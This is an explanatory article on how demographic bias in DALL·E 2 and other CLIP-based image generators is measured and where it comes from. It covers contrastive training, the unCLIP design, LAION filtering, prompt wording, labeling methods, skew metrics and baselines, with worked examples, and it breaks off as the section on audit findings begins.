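# Demographic bias in DALL·E 2 and other CLIP-based image generators: how it is measured and where it comes from

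## CLIP, contrastive training and the image generators built on them

DALL·E 2, made by the AI company OpenAI, generates images from text descriptions. OpenAI previewed it to a small group in April 2022 and opened a beta that July. Like many image generators of its time, it relies on CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI had trained on web images and their captions so that an image and its own caption get similar vectors. Given a neutral prompt, which asks for a person without stating gender, race or age, CLIP-based generators often return people of one gender and one race far more frequently than expected by chance.

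OpenAI knew from the start that DALL·E 2 showed demographic bias. Its "Risks and Limitations" document for the preview used pictures of lawyers and flight attendants as examples of gender and racial bias, as Vox reported in *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). OpenAI also found gender bias while preparing the training data. In a 2022 post on DALL·E 2's pre-training mitigations, it described training two copies of GLIDE, its earlier image generator. One copy learned from the full set of captioned images, and the other from what remained after filters that looked only at the images had removed violent and sexual pictures. For the prompt "a ceo", the first copy produced more men than women, while the second produced almost only men.

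OpenAI expected that most of the original imbalance came from the training data. It hypothesized that the rest came from filtering out sexual content, which would remove more images of women if the data showed women in sexualized contexts more often, even if women and men appeared in roughly equal numbers. A set of pictures may therefore be skewed because the data has too few images of a group, because the captions and settings around the group differ, or because the training method amplifies small differences. Contrastive training, the method behind CLIP, is usually suspected of this amplification.

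### How contrastive training works

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from public sources on the internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, starting from all words that occur at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. The cap roughly evens out the number of pairs per topic but doesn't control who appears in the images for each topic.

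CLIP's developers first trained a network to predict an image's caption word by word. A simpler baseline, which predicted which words occurred in the caption but ignored their order, learned to recognize objects three times faster. Replacing word prediction with contrastive training, in which the model learns only to match whole captions to images, improved efficiency by another factor of four.

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length (1,024 of them in the CLIP inside DALL·E 2). Because both kinds of embedding live in the same space, one can compare a picture with a sentence directly. The measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

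cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. CLIP scales every embedding to length one, so the cosine for two embeddings is their dot product.

A training step takes a batch of N image-caption pairs. The encoders embed all N images and all N captions, and the cosine similarity of every image with every caption fills an N × N matrix. The N entries on the diagonal belong to true pairs, and the other N² − N entries belong to mismatched ones. Write sᵢⱼ for the similarity of image i and caption j, and τ for a positive number called the temperature. The loss is then the average of two parts:

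L(images) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

L(captions) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ]

L = ½ [ L(images) + L(captions) ]

The fraction inside L(images) is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image i, out of all captions in the batch. L(captions) is defined the same way, but for matching each caption to the images in the batch. Training adjusts both encoders to reduce L.

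Take a batch of three photographs, with invented similarities:

| | "CEO addresses shareholders" | "Flight attendant serves coffee" | "Dog on a beach" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man in a suit at a podium | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Woman in uniform in an aircraft aisle | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Dog on sand | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Dividing the first row by τ = 0.1 gives 3.0, 2.0 and 0.5, whose exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1.6. The right caption therefore has a probability of 20.1/29.1, or 0.69, and the negative logarithm of that is 0.37. The other two photographs contribute 0.50 and 0.15, so L(images) is about 0.34. The columns give 0.43, 0.46 and 0.13, so L(captions) and L are also about 0.34. If the model had no information and all nine similarities were equal, L would be log 3, or about 1.10.

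The temperature, τ, sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. The first photograph is 0.10 more similar to its own caption than to the flight attendant's. At τ = 0.1, that makes the right caption 2.7 times as probable as the wrong one, and at τ = 0.01, about 22,000 times. Radford and colleagues had the model learn the value during training, starting from 0.07, with a minimum of 0.01. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with its own caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

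This loss has no term for gender or race. But the model can use any visible difference between the man at the podium and the woman in the aisle to match each photograph to its caption. If most photographs captioned "CEO" show men, a man's appearance is one of the clues it can use for that caption.

### Where CLIP enters image generation

CLIP produces only embeddings, not images. Engineers have connected it to image generators in four ways, and a bias in CLIP would affect the finished image through a different mechanism in each.

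The earliest systems used CLIP to steer a separate generator. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) uses VQGAN, a network already trained to turn an internal code into an image. The process starts from random values. CLIP embeds the candidate image and the prompt, and a distance between the two embeddings serves as the loss. The program differentiates through CLIP to find how to change the code to reduce this loss, and repeats this 400 times. Because the signal from a single image is noisy, each step averages over many randomly cropped, flipped and recolored copies of the candidate. Neither network is trained further. *StyleCLIP* (Patashnik, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses CLIP to edit images from StyleGAN, another pretrained generator, for instance to give a person a particular hairstyle. In these systems, only CLIP measures how well a picture fits the words, although the generator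 still limits what the picture can contain.

The same method works on diffusion models, which include DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it over many steps. CLIP-guided diffusion uses CLIP's gradient at each step to make the partly denoised image match the prompt better. This is one form of guidance, the general term for methods that make a generator follow its prompt more closely than it otherwise would.

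Most later systems use classifier-free guidance, which needs no CLIP gradient. During training the model sometimes sees an image without its caption, so that it can later make two predictions at every step, one with the prompt and one without. The sampler then exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + g × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

Setting the guidance scale g to 1 gives ordinary sampling. Larger values usually give sharper pictures that fit the prompt better but vary less. Guidance could therefore change the mix of people in the output even when the training data stay the same, which makes it harder to trace a skew to its source.

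Versions 1 and 2 of Stable Diffusion, a family of generators with public weights, use CLIP only to encode the prompt. The text encoder produces one vector for each piece of the text, and the diffusion model takes these vectors as input. Version 1 uses the encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, and version 2 uses one from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation. Neither version uses CLIP's image encoder or computes a cosine similarity when generating a picture, so CLIP can affect the picture only through its representation of the words.

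DALL·E 2 makes CLIP's embedding space an intermediate stop between caption and picture, an arrangement that needs a closer look below.

CLIP's similarity scores are also used to filter training data and to choose among outputs. The main example of filtering is LAION, a family of public datasets of web images with captions. For *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) collected images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, that came with alt-text, the description a web page supplies in case an image cannot load. They discarded texts under five characters and image files under five kilobytes. Then they computed the cosine similarity of each image and its text, using OpenAI's CLIP for English pairs and a multilingual CLIP for the rest, and deleted English pairs below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26. This step cut about 50 billion pairs to just under 6 billion. According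 to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), the earlier LAION-400M used a cut-off of 0.3, while DataComp, another public collection, kept the top 30 percent of its pairs.

A model trained on LAION thus learns only from pairs that some version of CLIP scored as a good match (OpenAI's own, for the English pairs), even if the model has no CLIP component. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) makes this connection for OpenCLIP, which was trained on LAION data. This filtering also complicates comparisons between generators "with" and "without" CLIP, because some of those "without" it were trained on data that CLIP had selected.

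### The architecture of DALL·E 2

Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, called their design unCLIP, because it runs CLIP's image encoder in reverse. The prior turns a caption into a CLIP image embedding, and the decoder turns that embedding into a picture. With x for the image, y for the caption and z for the image's CLIP embedding:

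P(x | y) = P(x, z | y) = P(x | z, y) · P(z | y)

The first step holds because each image has exactly one embedding, and the second is the chain rule of probability. P(z | y) is the prior and P(x | z, y) is the decoder. To generate an image, the system samples an embedding from the prior and then an image from the decoder.

OpenAI trained CLIP first, with the contrastive loss, and froze it. The prior and the decoder then learned with diffusion losses. The prior receives the caption, CLIP's embedding of the caption and an image embedding with noise added, and training minimizes the squared distance between its output and the clean embedding:

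L(prior) = E ‖ f(zₜ, t, y) − z ‖²

Here zₜ is the embedding after t steps of added noise, f is the prior's network, and E is the average over training examples and noise levels. The decoder is a version of GLIDE with 3.5 billion parameters that takes the CLIP embedding as an extra input. It produces a 64 × 64 pixel image, which two more diffusion models enlarge to 256 × 256 and then to 1024 × 1024.

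Because CLIP already places captions and images in one space, an image generator might not need a prior, and Ramesh and colleagues tested this. They compared the options by FID, which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones (lower is better). Feeding the decoder the caption's embedding in place of an image embedding gave an FID of 16.55. A small decoder trained on caption embeddings gave 9.16, and a small prior and decoder together gave 7.99.

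The prior also matters for bias. A caption such as "a photo of a doctor" has a single text embedding but fits many pictures, and the prior can produce many different image embeddings from it. To the extent that these embeddings encode a person's apparent gender or race, the mix of people depends on what the prior learned from captioned images, which it was trained on without a contrastive loss. The decoder fills in whatever the embedding leaves open. A skew in DALL·E 2's pictures could therefore come from the way CLIP arranges its embedding space, from the points the prior samples in that space, or from the decoder, so the skew alone does not show that contrastive training caused it.

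DALL·E 2 also uses CLIP when it generates an image. For each caption, the prior draws two image embeddings and keeps the one with the higher dot product with the caption's embedding. If 70 percent of the prior's draws for "a CEO" were men and CLIP always scored men above women, this selection would raise the share of men to 91 percent, because a woman would appear only when both draws were women. This is the extreme case, and Ramesh and colleagues did not measure how the selection affects gender or race.

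"Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents", the DALL·E 2 paper, reports a test of variety in general. Raters compared grids of 16 pictures that DALL·E 2 and GLIDE had made for the same everyday captions, and they judged DALL·E 2's grid more diverse about 70 percent of the time when it used the diffusion prior. GLIDE's pictures converge on one camera angle and color scheme as guidance rises. DALL·E 2's embedding fixes the content before decoding, so guiding the decoder does not make the content less varied. However, raters were not told to look at the people, and a set of pictures can vary in angle, light and setting while every person in it is a white man. The paper has one sentence on bias, which states that more research is needed on how this change of architecture affects the biases a model learns from data.

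### Closed data and open substitutes

OpenAI has disclosed little about the training data. It trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. For the models in the paper, Ramesh and colleagues trained CLIP on about 650 million images and the prior and decoder on a subset of about 250 million, because the noisier remainder made the pictures worse. The public used a different version, trained for longer on a larger dataset that OpenAI had filtered for safety and aesthetic quality. OpenAI released neither the images nor the captions, so nobody outside the company can count, for example, how many of the pictures captioned "CEO" show women.

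Researchers cannot access the CLIP model used in DALL·E 2. It is larger than any model that Radford and colleagues described, and it was trained on additional data. Researchers who test the public CLIP are therefore testing a closely related but different model.

In July 2022 OpenAI added a technique to the DALL·E 2 service, outside the model, for prompts that describe a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. Pictures from the public service after that date reflect both the model and this correction.

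OpenAI notified developers of DALL·E 2's shutdown on November 14, 2025 and removed the model from its API on May 12, 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. It recommended three replacements but has since scheduled two of them for shutdown, in October and December 2026. Notebookcheck reported in *DALL-E leaves ChatGPT on August 30* (2026) that the DALL-E tool inside ChatGPT was due to be removed on that date. OpenAI's newer generators use a different design. The one it introduced in March 2025 is part of the multimodal model GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). Auditors can no longer generate new images with DALL·E 2 through the API, so work on it depends on images collected while it was running.

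For these reasons, much of the research on causes has moved to LAION and Stable Diffusion. Schuhmann and colleagues built LAION-5B because the large datasets behind CLIP and its successors were private. For each image-caption pair, they published the image's web address, the caption and the CLIP similarity. Stable Diffusion was trained on subsets of LAION-5B, so researchers can look up training images whose captions contain a given word, count the people in them, and compare the result with the images the model generates. CLIP models trained on LAION-400M matched or came close to OpenAI's on a range of tests. The team advised against using the dataset in deployed systems without carefully examining the biases of the resulting models.

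Findings about Stable Diffusion may not hold for DALL·E 2, because Stable Diffusion has no prior, uses CLIP only to encode text, and was trained on data that was filtered differently. A cause of bias established in Stable Diffusion is a reasonable hypothesis about DALL·E 2, and will probably remain one because the original training data is not public.

### Underrepresentation, association bias and amplification

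Open data makes it possible to separate three things that people often call by the one name of bias.

A group is underrepresented in a dataset when it makes up a low share of all the people in it. If 200 of the 1,000 people shown in a collection are women, women are underrepresented relative to an even split, whatever the captions contain.

Association bias concerns which words or roles are paired with which group. Suppose a dataset shows 1,000 people, 500 of them women, but only 10 of the 100 people captioned "CEO" are women. The dataset is balanced overall, but "CEO" is still associated with men. Adding more pictures of women at random would do little to change this, because few of them would be captioned "CEO".

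A generator amplifies bias when its images are more skewed than its training data. If 25 of every 100 people captioned "CEO" in the data are women, and the generator draws a woman for that prompt 5 times in 100, it has amplified the bias. If it draws a woman 25 times in 100, it has matched the data, but women are still underrepresented relative to an even split.

In the GLIDE experiment, OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after filtering and found that the filters had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14 percent and that of "man" by 6 percent. If OpenAI's hypothesis about the cause is right, the filters turned a difference in how the data showed women into a difference in how many women remained. The filtered model produced almost no women as CEOs. OpenAI called this an amplification of bias, but it was comparing two models trained on different data. Determining whether either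 model exaggerated the bias in its own training set would require counting the men and women captioned as CEOs in each set.

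## How to measure demographic skew in generated images

To measure demographic skew, researchers write a neutral prompt, generate many images from it, label the perceived gender or race of the people shown, and compare each group's share with a baseline. The wording of the prompt, the labeling method and the baseline can each change the result substantially.

### Writing the prompts

Most studies prompt for people by occupation. In *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) reviewed 36 papers, of which 32 dealt with gender, and 23 of those looked at occupations. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues used "Photo portrait of a" followed by one of 146 occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, so they could compare the images with workforce figures. They chose that phrase over "Photo of", "Portrait of" and "Close up of" because it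 gave the most realistic pictures. In *Supplementary Materials for DALL-EVAL*, Cho, Zala and Bansal wrote "a person who works as a" before each profession.

Other prompts use objects or traits. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) combined objects with actions, as in "a person wearing a watch", and also used the prompt "a person who looks like a [profession]". *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models* (2023) used 150 prompts such as "a confident doctor at the mall" and estimated how much each word influenced the gender in the picture. "Caring", "sensitive" and "salon" shifted the pictures toward women, while "confident" and "rational" shifted them toward men. If an occupation prompt includes an adjective or place, the measured skew therefore reflects those words as well as the occupation.

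Even words that seem interchangeable can matter. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, gave Stable Diffusion four prompts that began "A photo with the face of" and had people label about 2,000 of the resulting images:

| Ending of the prompt | Women |
|---|---|
| "an individual" | 18.6% |
| "one person" | 22.6% |
| "a human being" | 26.2% |
| "a person" | 54.8% |

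An audit using only the prompt "a person" would find close to equal numbers of men and women, while one using only "an individual" would find more than four men for every woman.

Phrases that set the scene also cause variation. "At work" can add uniforms, tools and workplaces, which a "headshot" mostly leaves out. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) included both among five wordings for each of 20 occupations. Its prompt sensitivity index is the standard deviation of the percentage of men across the five wordings, and it averaged between 9.6 and 13.3 points in four versions of Stable Diffusion. But the study generated only 20 images per wording, so much of the index could be noise. If the images are independent, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 11 points when the true share of men is 50 percent, and about 9 points when it is 80 percent.

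One precaution is to average results over many paraphrases of a prompt. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) used a language model to write ten for each occupation, all intended to be neutral. But the prompts for "model" included a close-up "with minimalist makeup" and a photo of a model "showcasing jewelry", which probably produce more images of women. Leaving out gendered words is not enough to make a prompt neutral. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) deliberately searches for prompts that look neutral but still skew the output.

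Prompts that name a group provide a baseline for comparison with prompts that don't. They show what a generator draws when asked for, say, a Black woman, and whether it can draw her as a doctor. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) crossed 14 ethnic or national terms with two sexes and eight occupations, then left out one kind of term to see what each of 27 generators drew by default. If a generator draws Black women as doctors on request but almost never otherwise, the skew is in its defaults rather than in what it can draw.

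Prompts can use surnames and places as proxies for race, as in "a person with the last name Chen". *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses these proxies because the US census reports the racial make-up of people with a given surname or in a given place. The prompts also specify a plain, frontal ID-style portrait, which makes the person easier to label but leaves out the clothes and settings that would appear in ordinary use.

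A generator may also receive more than the prompt the researcher typed. Some newer generators use a language model to read the prompt along with built-in instructions, called a system prompt. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) presents evidence that these instructions can introduce demographic assumptions. OpenAI's July 2022 correction to the DALL·E 2 service creates a similar problem. Luccioni and colleagues had access only through the API, so they could not control for hidden changes to their prompts or confirm that the same model generated their images on different days.

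### Labeling the people

People in generated images have no gender or race of their own, so a label records only how a viewer perceives them or a program classifies them. Some images can't be labeled clearly because they show several people, a masked surgeon or a figure seen from behind. If 100 images show 60 men, 20 women and 20 people whose gender is unclear, women are 20 percent of all images but 25 percent of the labeled ones. Researchers should state which share they report and how many images they left out, since unclear cases may be more common in some occupations than in others.

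Human raters are the usual standard for checking automatic labels, but they disagree too, especially about race. Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of images on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

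In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), two people labeled 648 images from that dataset. Their kappa for perceived race or ethnicity was 0.654, which would mean they agreed on roughly 70 percent of the images if the seven groups and an "unclear" class were used about equally often. They often disagreed about who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who looked East Asian or Southeast Asian. The team's trained classifier agreed with the human raters almost as well as they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.638. A better classifier would not settle these disagreements, because there is no agreed answer for it to match.

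Agreement is higher with fewer categories. Mucher and colleagues used five, and two members of their team reached a kappa of 0.786 on 300 generated images. Agreement between the humans and Gemini, the Google model that labeled the full set, averaged 0.715. It was much lower for the Hispanic category, where most disagreements were over whether a person was Hispanic or White. A low count of Hispanic people may therefore be partly due to how the labeler distinguishes the two categories.

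Gender labels are more consistent. Girrbach and colleagues found no case in which their classifier labeled a person male and a human rater labeled the same person female, or the reverse. But when a person was mostly hidden, the classifier sometimes inferred gender from clothing where the raters chose "unclear". With occupation prompts, a classifier that labels people in suits as male will count more men among the CEOs.

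#### CLIP as a classifier

CLIP can label an image without further training. The researcher embeds the image and two captions, such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", and picks the caption with the higher cosine similarity to the image. This method requires few resources, and many audits have used it. Its accuracy depends heavily on the pictures, and perhaps on the version of CLIP. Cho and colleagues measured 65.8 percent accuracy for gender on Adience, a set of face photographs, while Teo and colleagues measured 98.7 percent on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits.

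Using CLIP to label the output of a CLIP-based generator is also circular. If CLIP associates "CEO" with men, it may label an ambiguous person in a suit as a man. Suppose a generator draws 50 women and 50 men as CEOs, and CLIP mislabels 30 percent of the women and 2 percent of the men. The count would be 35 + 1 = 36 women out of 100 people, so a balanced generator would appear skewed. DALL·E 2's decoder also makes each picture from a CLIP image embedding, so running CLIP on the picture may partly recover that embedding, including features that a human viewer would not notice.

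The same circularity affects comparisons between a generator that uses CLIP and one that doesn't. If the labeler shares a bias with only one of them, part of the measured difference may come from the labels.

#### Visual question answering and face classifiers

Visual question answering models answer questions about images in words. Cho and colleagues asked one such model, BLIP-2, whether "the person looks like a male or a female", after finding that other phrasings gave less accurate answers. BLIP-2 was right for 82.4 percent of the Adience photographs and agreed with a human expert on 99.2 percent of generated images. However, the expert skipped images in which the gender was not reasonably clear, so the second figure covers only the easier cases. Wan and colleagues report that Wan and Chang found BLIP-2 fails on complicated images, such as those with several people.

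An open question avoids forcing a choice but yields fewer usable answers. Luccioni and colleagues asked BLIP, an earlier model, "What word best describes this person's appearance?" Only 46 percent of the answers contained a gendered word or a neutral descriptor such as "person". For doctors, 70 percent of the answers named the profession, so any gender share would rest on a minority of the images. With a captioning model instead, about 98 percent of the captions contained gendered words or neutral descriptors. Vice and colleagues also used captions and counted how often words such as "man" and "woman" occurred.

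Neither approach is fully independent of CLIP. Luccioni and colleagues used a BLIP model trained partly on LAION-400M, a dataset of images selected with CLIP. Checking a random sample by hand is still necessary.

Face classifiers such as FairFace and DeepFace are trained on photographs of real people and may do worse on generated images. Gupta and Brown compared DeepFace's gender labels with one author's judgment on 50 images, and the two agreed on 48 (96 percent). With only 50 images, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 13 percent. That range is too wide for a group that appears in only a tenth of the images, as the worked example below shows.

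Most labeling methods also leave out non-binary people. A classifier with only two gender outputs will find no non-binary people in any set of images. Wan and colleagues surveyed 36 papers, and only 6 looked beyond two genders. Adding a third output would not solve this, because no particular appearance makes a person non-binary. Researchers can study what a generator draws when a prompt contains the word "non-binary", but they cannot count non-binary people in images generated from neutral prompts.

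#### Skin tone

Skin tone is easier to define than race because it is a color. One common measure, the individual typology angle, is calculated from the L* and b* coordinates of the CIELAB color space. L* runs from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and b* runs from blue to yellow.

ITA = arctan( (L* − 50) / b* ) × 180/π

A larger angle means lighter skin. But pixel color depends on lighting as well as skin, both in photographs and in generated images that imitate them. The same person has a lower L* in a dim workshop than in a bright office, so a difference in lighting between occupations can look like a difference in skin tone.

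Cho and colleagues tested several ways to measure skin tone in generated images. They trained two annotators on the ten-tone Monk scale until their answers were on average 0.61 steps from the reference, then had them label 78 images from Stable Diffusion. The automatic method that came closest to the annotators' judgments cropped the face, estimated the skin color with the effect of lighting removed, and computed the individual typology angle (ITA) from that color. However, skin tone can't replace perceived race, because people of the same perceived race vary widely in skin tone.

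### Comparing images without labels

Luccioni and colleagues developed a way to measure skew without assigning a gender or race to anyone in the images. They generate one set of images from identity prompts and another from occupation prompts, then compare the two sets to see which identity images each occupation's images most resemble.

They began with 68 identity prompts of the form "Photo portrait of a [ethnicity] [gender] at work", combining 17 options for ethnicity with "man", "woman", "non-binary person" and the unspecified "person". The words "at work" gave these images settings similar to those in the occupation images. DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion each produced ten images per prompt, for a total of 2,040.

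BLIP turned each image into an embedding while processing a question about the person's appearance. This focused the embedding on the person, and the team found BLIP's embeddings better suited to the task than those from CLIP's image encoder. A clustering algorithm then merged similar images step by step until 24 regions remained. The team described each region by the most frequent terms in the prompts for its images, then assigned every occupation image to a region.

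The largest region received 40.1 percent of all occupation images. The most common ethnicity terms in its identity prompts were "Caucasian" and "White". The most common gender term was the unspecified "person", followed by "man", so images from prompts that didn't specify gender often resembled those of men.

To compare generators, the team sorted the occupations into five groups by women's share of each occupation's US workforce. For each group, they calculated the share of images in regions where "woman" was one of the two most common gender terms. They did the same for Black workers, using regions where "Black" was among the four most common ethnicity terms.

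The method does not force an ambiguous face into a category, and it can pick up combinations of gender and ethnicity. But it still depends on how the generators draw each group. If they give nearly every "woman" long hair, the method may place a picture of a short-haired female mechanic in a region associated with men. The regions are also mixed. In one region associated with women, the most common gender term was "non-binary", so the share of images in such regions only approximates the share of women.

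### Turning labels into a number

The simplest measure of skew subtracts the baseline from the observed share. For group g, with share p(g) among the generated people and share b(g) in the baseline:

skew(g) = p(g) − b(g)

A negative value means that the group appears less often than in the baseline. To summarize several groups at once, one can use the total variation distance, which Mucher and colleagues applied to race:

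TVD = ½ Σ | p(g) − b(g) |

It equals the share of images that would have to show a person from a different group for the output to match the baseline. With two groups, it is the absolute value of the skew for either group.

Entropy measures how evenly the people are spread over the groups:

H = − Σ p(g) log₂ p(g)

With two groups, the entropy H is 1 when the shares are equal and 0 when everyone belongs to the same group. For 10 percent women and 90 percent men, it is 0.47. It is also 0.47 for 90 percent women and 10 percent men, because entropy does not show which group is underrepresented. Entropy implicitly uses equal shares as the baseline, since it is highest when all groups have the same share.

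Association tests compare embeddings instead of counting people. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *T2IAT*, adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair concepts such as "career" and "male". Suppose the two concepts are career and family. The researchers generate neutral images for each, from prompts like "a person focusing on career", and then gendered ones in which a word such as "man" or "woman" replaces "person". For a neutral image x, with A the matching images of men and B those of women, the association is:

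Asc(x) = mean of cos(x, a) over a in A − mean of cos(x, b) over b in B

A positive value means that the neutral image is closer to the images of men. Each career image is compared with men and women focusing on careers, and each family image with men and women focusing on family, which removes some of the effect of the setting. The test then compares the two concepts:

S = mean Asc over career images − mean Asc over family images

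d = S / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation of the associations, and d is the effect size. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. To get a p-value, the researchers shuffle the prompts between the two concepts 1,000 times and count how often the shuffled difference is larger than the real one.

For Stable Diffusion 2.1, Wang and colleagues found that career was more strongly associated with men than family was (d = 0.64, p < 0.001). For science and arts, the difference was small and not statistically significant (d = 0.19, p = 0.20), and they concluded that the model lacked this stereotype. But they also asked three students to look at 20 neutral images per concept and choose the closer gender:

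| Concept | Share of images judged closer to "male" |
|---|---|
| Science | 75% |
| Arts | 30% |
| Career | 75% |
| Family | 40% |

The students saw a larger gap between science and arts than between career and family, contrary to the test's result. The samples were small, but the disagreement is a reason for caution. The embeddings came from CLIP's image encoder, which may add biases, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. An association test is useful for concepts that are hard to count, such as pleasantness, but counting is a more direct way to find out how many women a generator draws.

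### Choosing a baseline

Equal shares are the simplest baseline. They require no outside data, so they work for prompts like "a confident person", for which there are no statistics, and they do not treat present inequality as correct. For gender, the target is 50 percent. For race, the target depends on how many categories the researcher uses. For the same images, it is 25 percent per group with four categories and about 14 percent with seven. Equal shares also count a generator as skewed if most of the nurses it draws are women, even though 87 percent of registered nurses in the United States are women.

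Comparing generated images with labor statistics shows whether a generator reflects the workforce or exaggerates its imbalances. The statistics have three weaknesses. First, they describe a single country, while people use generators around the world. Second, occupation names often don't match the official categories. Gupta and Brown compared "cleaner" with a figure of 46 percent women, which averages janitors, at about 29 percent, and housekeeping cleaners, at about 89 percent. "Scientist" combines physicists, of whom about 20 percent are women, with psychologists, at about 75 percent. The third weakness is moral. About five percent of US lawyers are Black, as Mucher and colleagues point out, and a generator that reproduced this figure exactly would repeat the results of past exclusion.

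The training data is the best baseline for finding the cause of a skew, because comparing generated images with it shows whether the model amplified a skew already in the data. This comparison does little to establish whether the output is acceptable, and researchers cannot make it for DALL·E 2.

These baselines suit different questions, so a study should name the one it uses and say how large a deviation it would count as a problem. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the literature either reports gaps or measures the distance to an ideal, without a rule for passing or failing. Any such rule has to allow for chance. In a sample of 100 images, a generator that is equally likely to draw a woman or a man will often produce anywhere from 40 to 60 women.

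### A worked example

Suppose a researcher generates 100 images of "a CEO", and an automatic labeler classifies 10 of them as women. The observed share q is 0.10. Another 100 images would give a somewhat different number, so the researcher needs a confidence interval. The Wilson interval works well for small shares:

[ q + z²/2n ± z √( q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

With n = 100 and z = 1.96, the value for 95 percent confidence, this gives 5.5 to 17.4 percent. (The simpler formula, q ± z√(q(1 − q)/n), can produce negative shares when a group is rare.)

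The next step is to correct for mistakes by the labeler. Let p be the true share of women, α(w) the probability that the labeler classifies a woman correctly, and α(m) the same for a man. The observed share combines women labeled correctly with men labeled as women:

q = p α(w) + (1 − p)(1 − α(m))

Solving for p gives the correction that Teo and colleagues use in their method, CLEAM:

p = ( q − (1 − α(m)) ) / ( α(w) + α(m) − 1 )

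If the labeler mislabels 5 percent of men as women and 5 percent of women as men, the corrected share of women is p = (0.10 − 0.05)/0.90, or about 5.6 percent. Nearly half of the ten images labeled as women probably show men, because there are so many images of men to mislabel. Applying the correction to both ends of the interval gives 0.6 to 13.8 percent.

Teo and colleagues observed a milder version of this error in practice. For the prompt ending in "an individual", CLIP classified 20.3 percent of the images as women, compared with 18.6 percent in the human labels, even though its accuracy was 98.7 percent. The correction brought the estimate to 18.7 percent. They also note that some published fairness improvements are smaller than the labeling errors they measured.

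The correction depends on accurate error rates. At an error rate of 2 percent, the estimate for the CEOs would be 8.3 percent women, and at 10 percent it would be zero. A check on 50 images can't reliably distinguish between these two error rates. The formula also assumes that the labeler makes the same mistakes on CEOs as on the pictures used to test it. If the labeler tends to label people in suits as men, it will miss women among the CEOs, and the correction could move the estimate in the wrong direction.

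Finally, the researcher compares the corrected share with a baseline. According to the labor statistics that Gupta and Brown use, 31 percent of US chief executives were women in 2023. The third row uses a hypothetical figure of 10 percent for the share of women among people captioned "CEO" in the training data.

| Baseline | Women in the baseline | Skew, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
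| Equal shares | 50% | −44.4 | −49.4 to −36.2 |
| US labor statistics | 31% | −25.4 | −30.4 to −17.2 |
| Training data (invented) | 10% | −4.4 | −9.4 to +3.8 |

The skew in the same 100 images is very large when measured against equal shares, and a little over half as large when measured against the workforce. When the images are compared with the invented training data, the interval for the skew includes zero, so the researcher could not conclude that the generator made the imbalance worse.

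More images would narrow the intervals. Estimating a share near 10 percent to within 2 points takes about 860 images, even with perfect labels. But the intervals cover only chance variation among images from one prompt. Results differed by up to 36 points across the four near-synonyms that Teo and colleagues tested, so a researcher with a fixed budget will often learn more by testing several wordings than by generating more images from one.

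## What audits found in DALL·E 2 and similar generators

OpenAI published the first account of demographic skew in DALL·E 2 in the "Risks and Limitations" document for the April 2022 preview. It warned that the model overrepresented white people and Western settings by default. In its examples, the prompts "lawyer", "CEO" and "builder" produced pictures of men, while "flight attendant" and "assistant" produced pictures of women. OpenAI gave no counts or baseline for these examples, so they indicated the direction of the skew but not its size.

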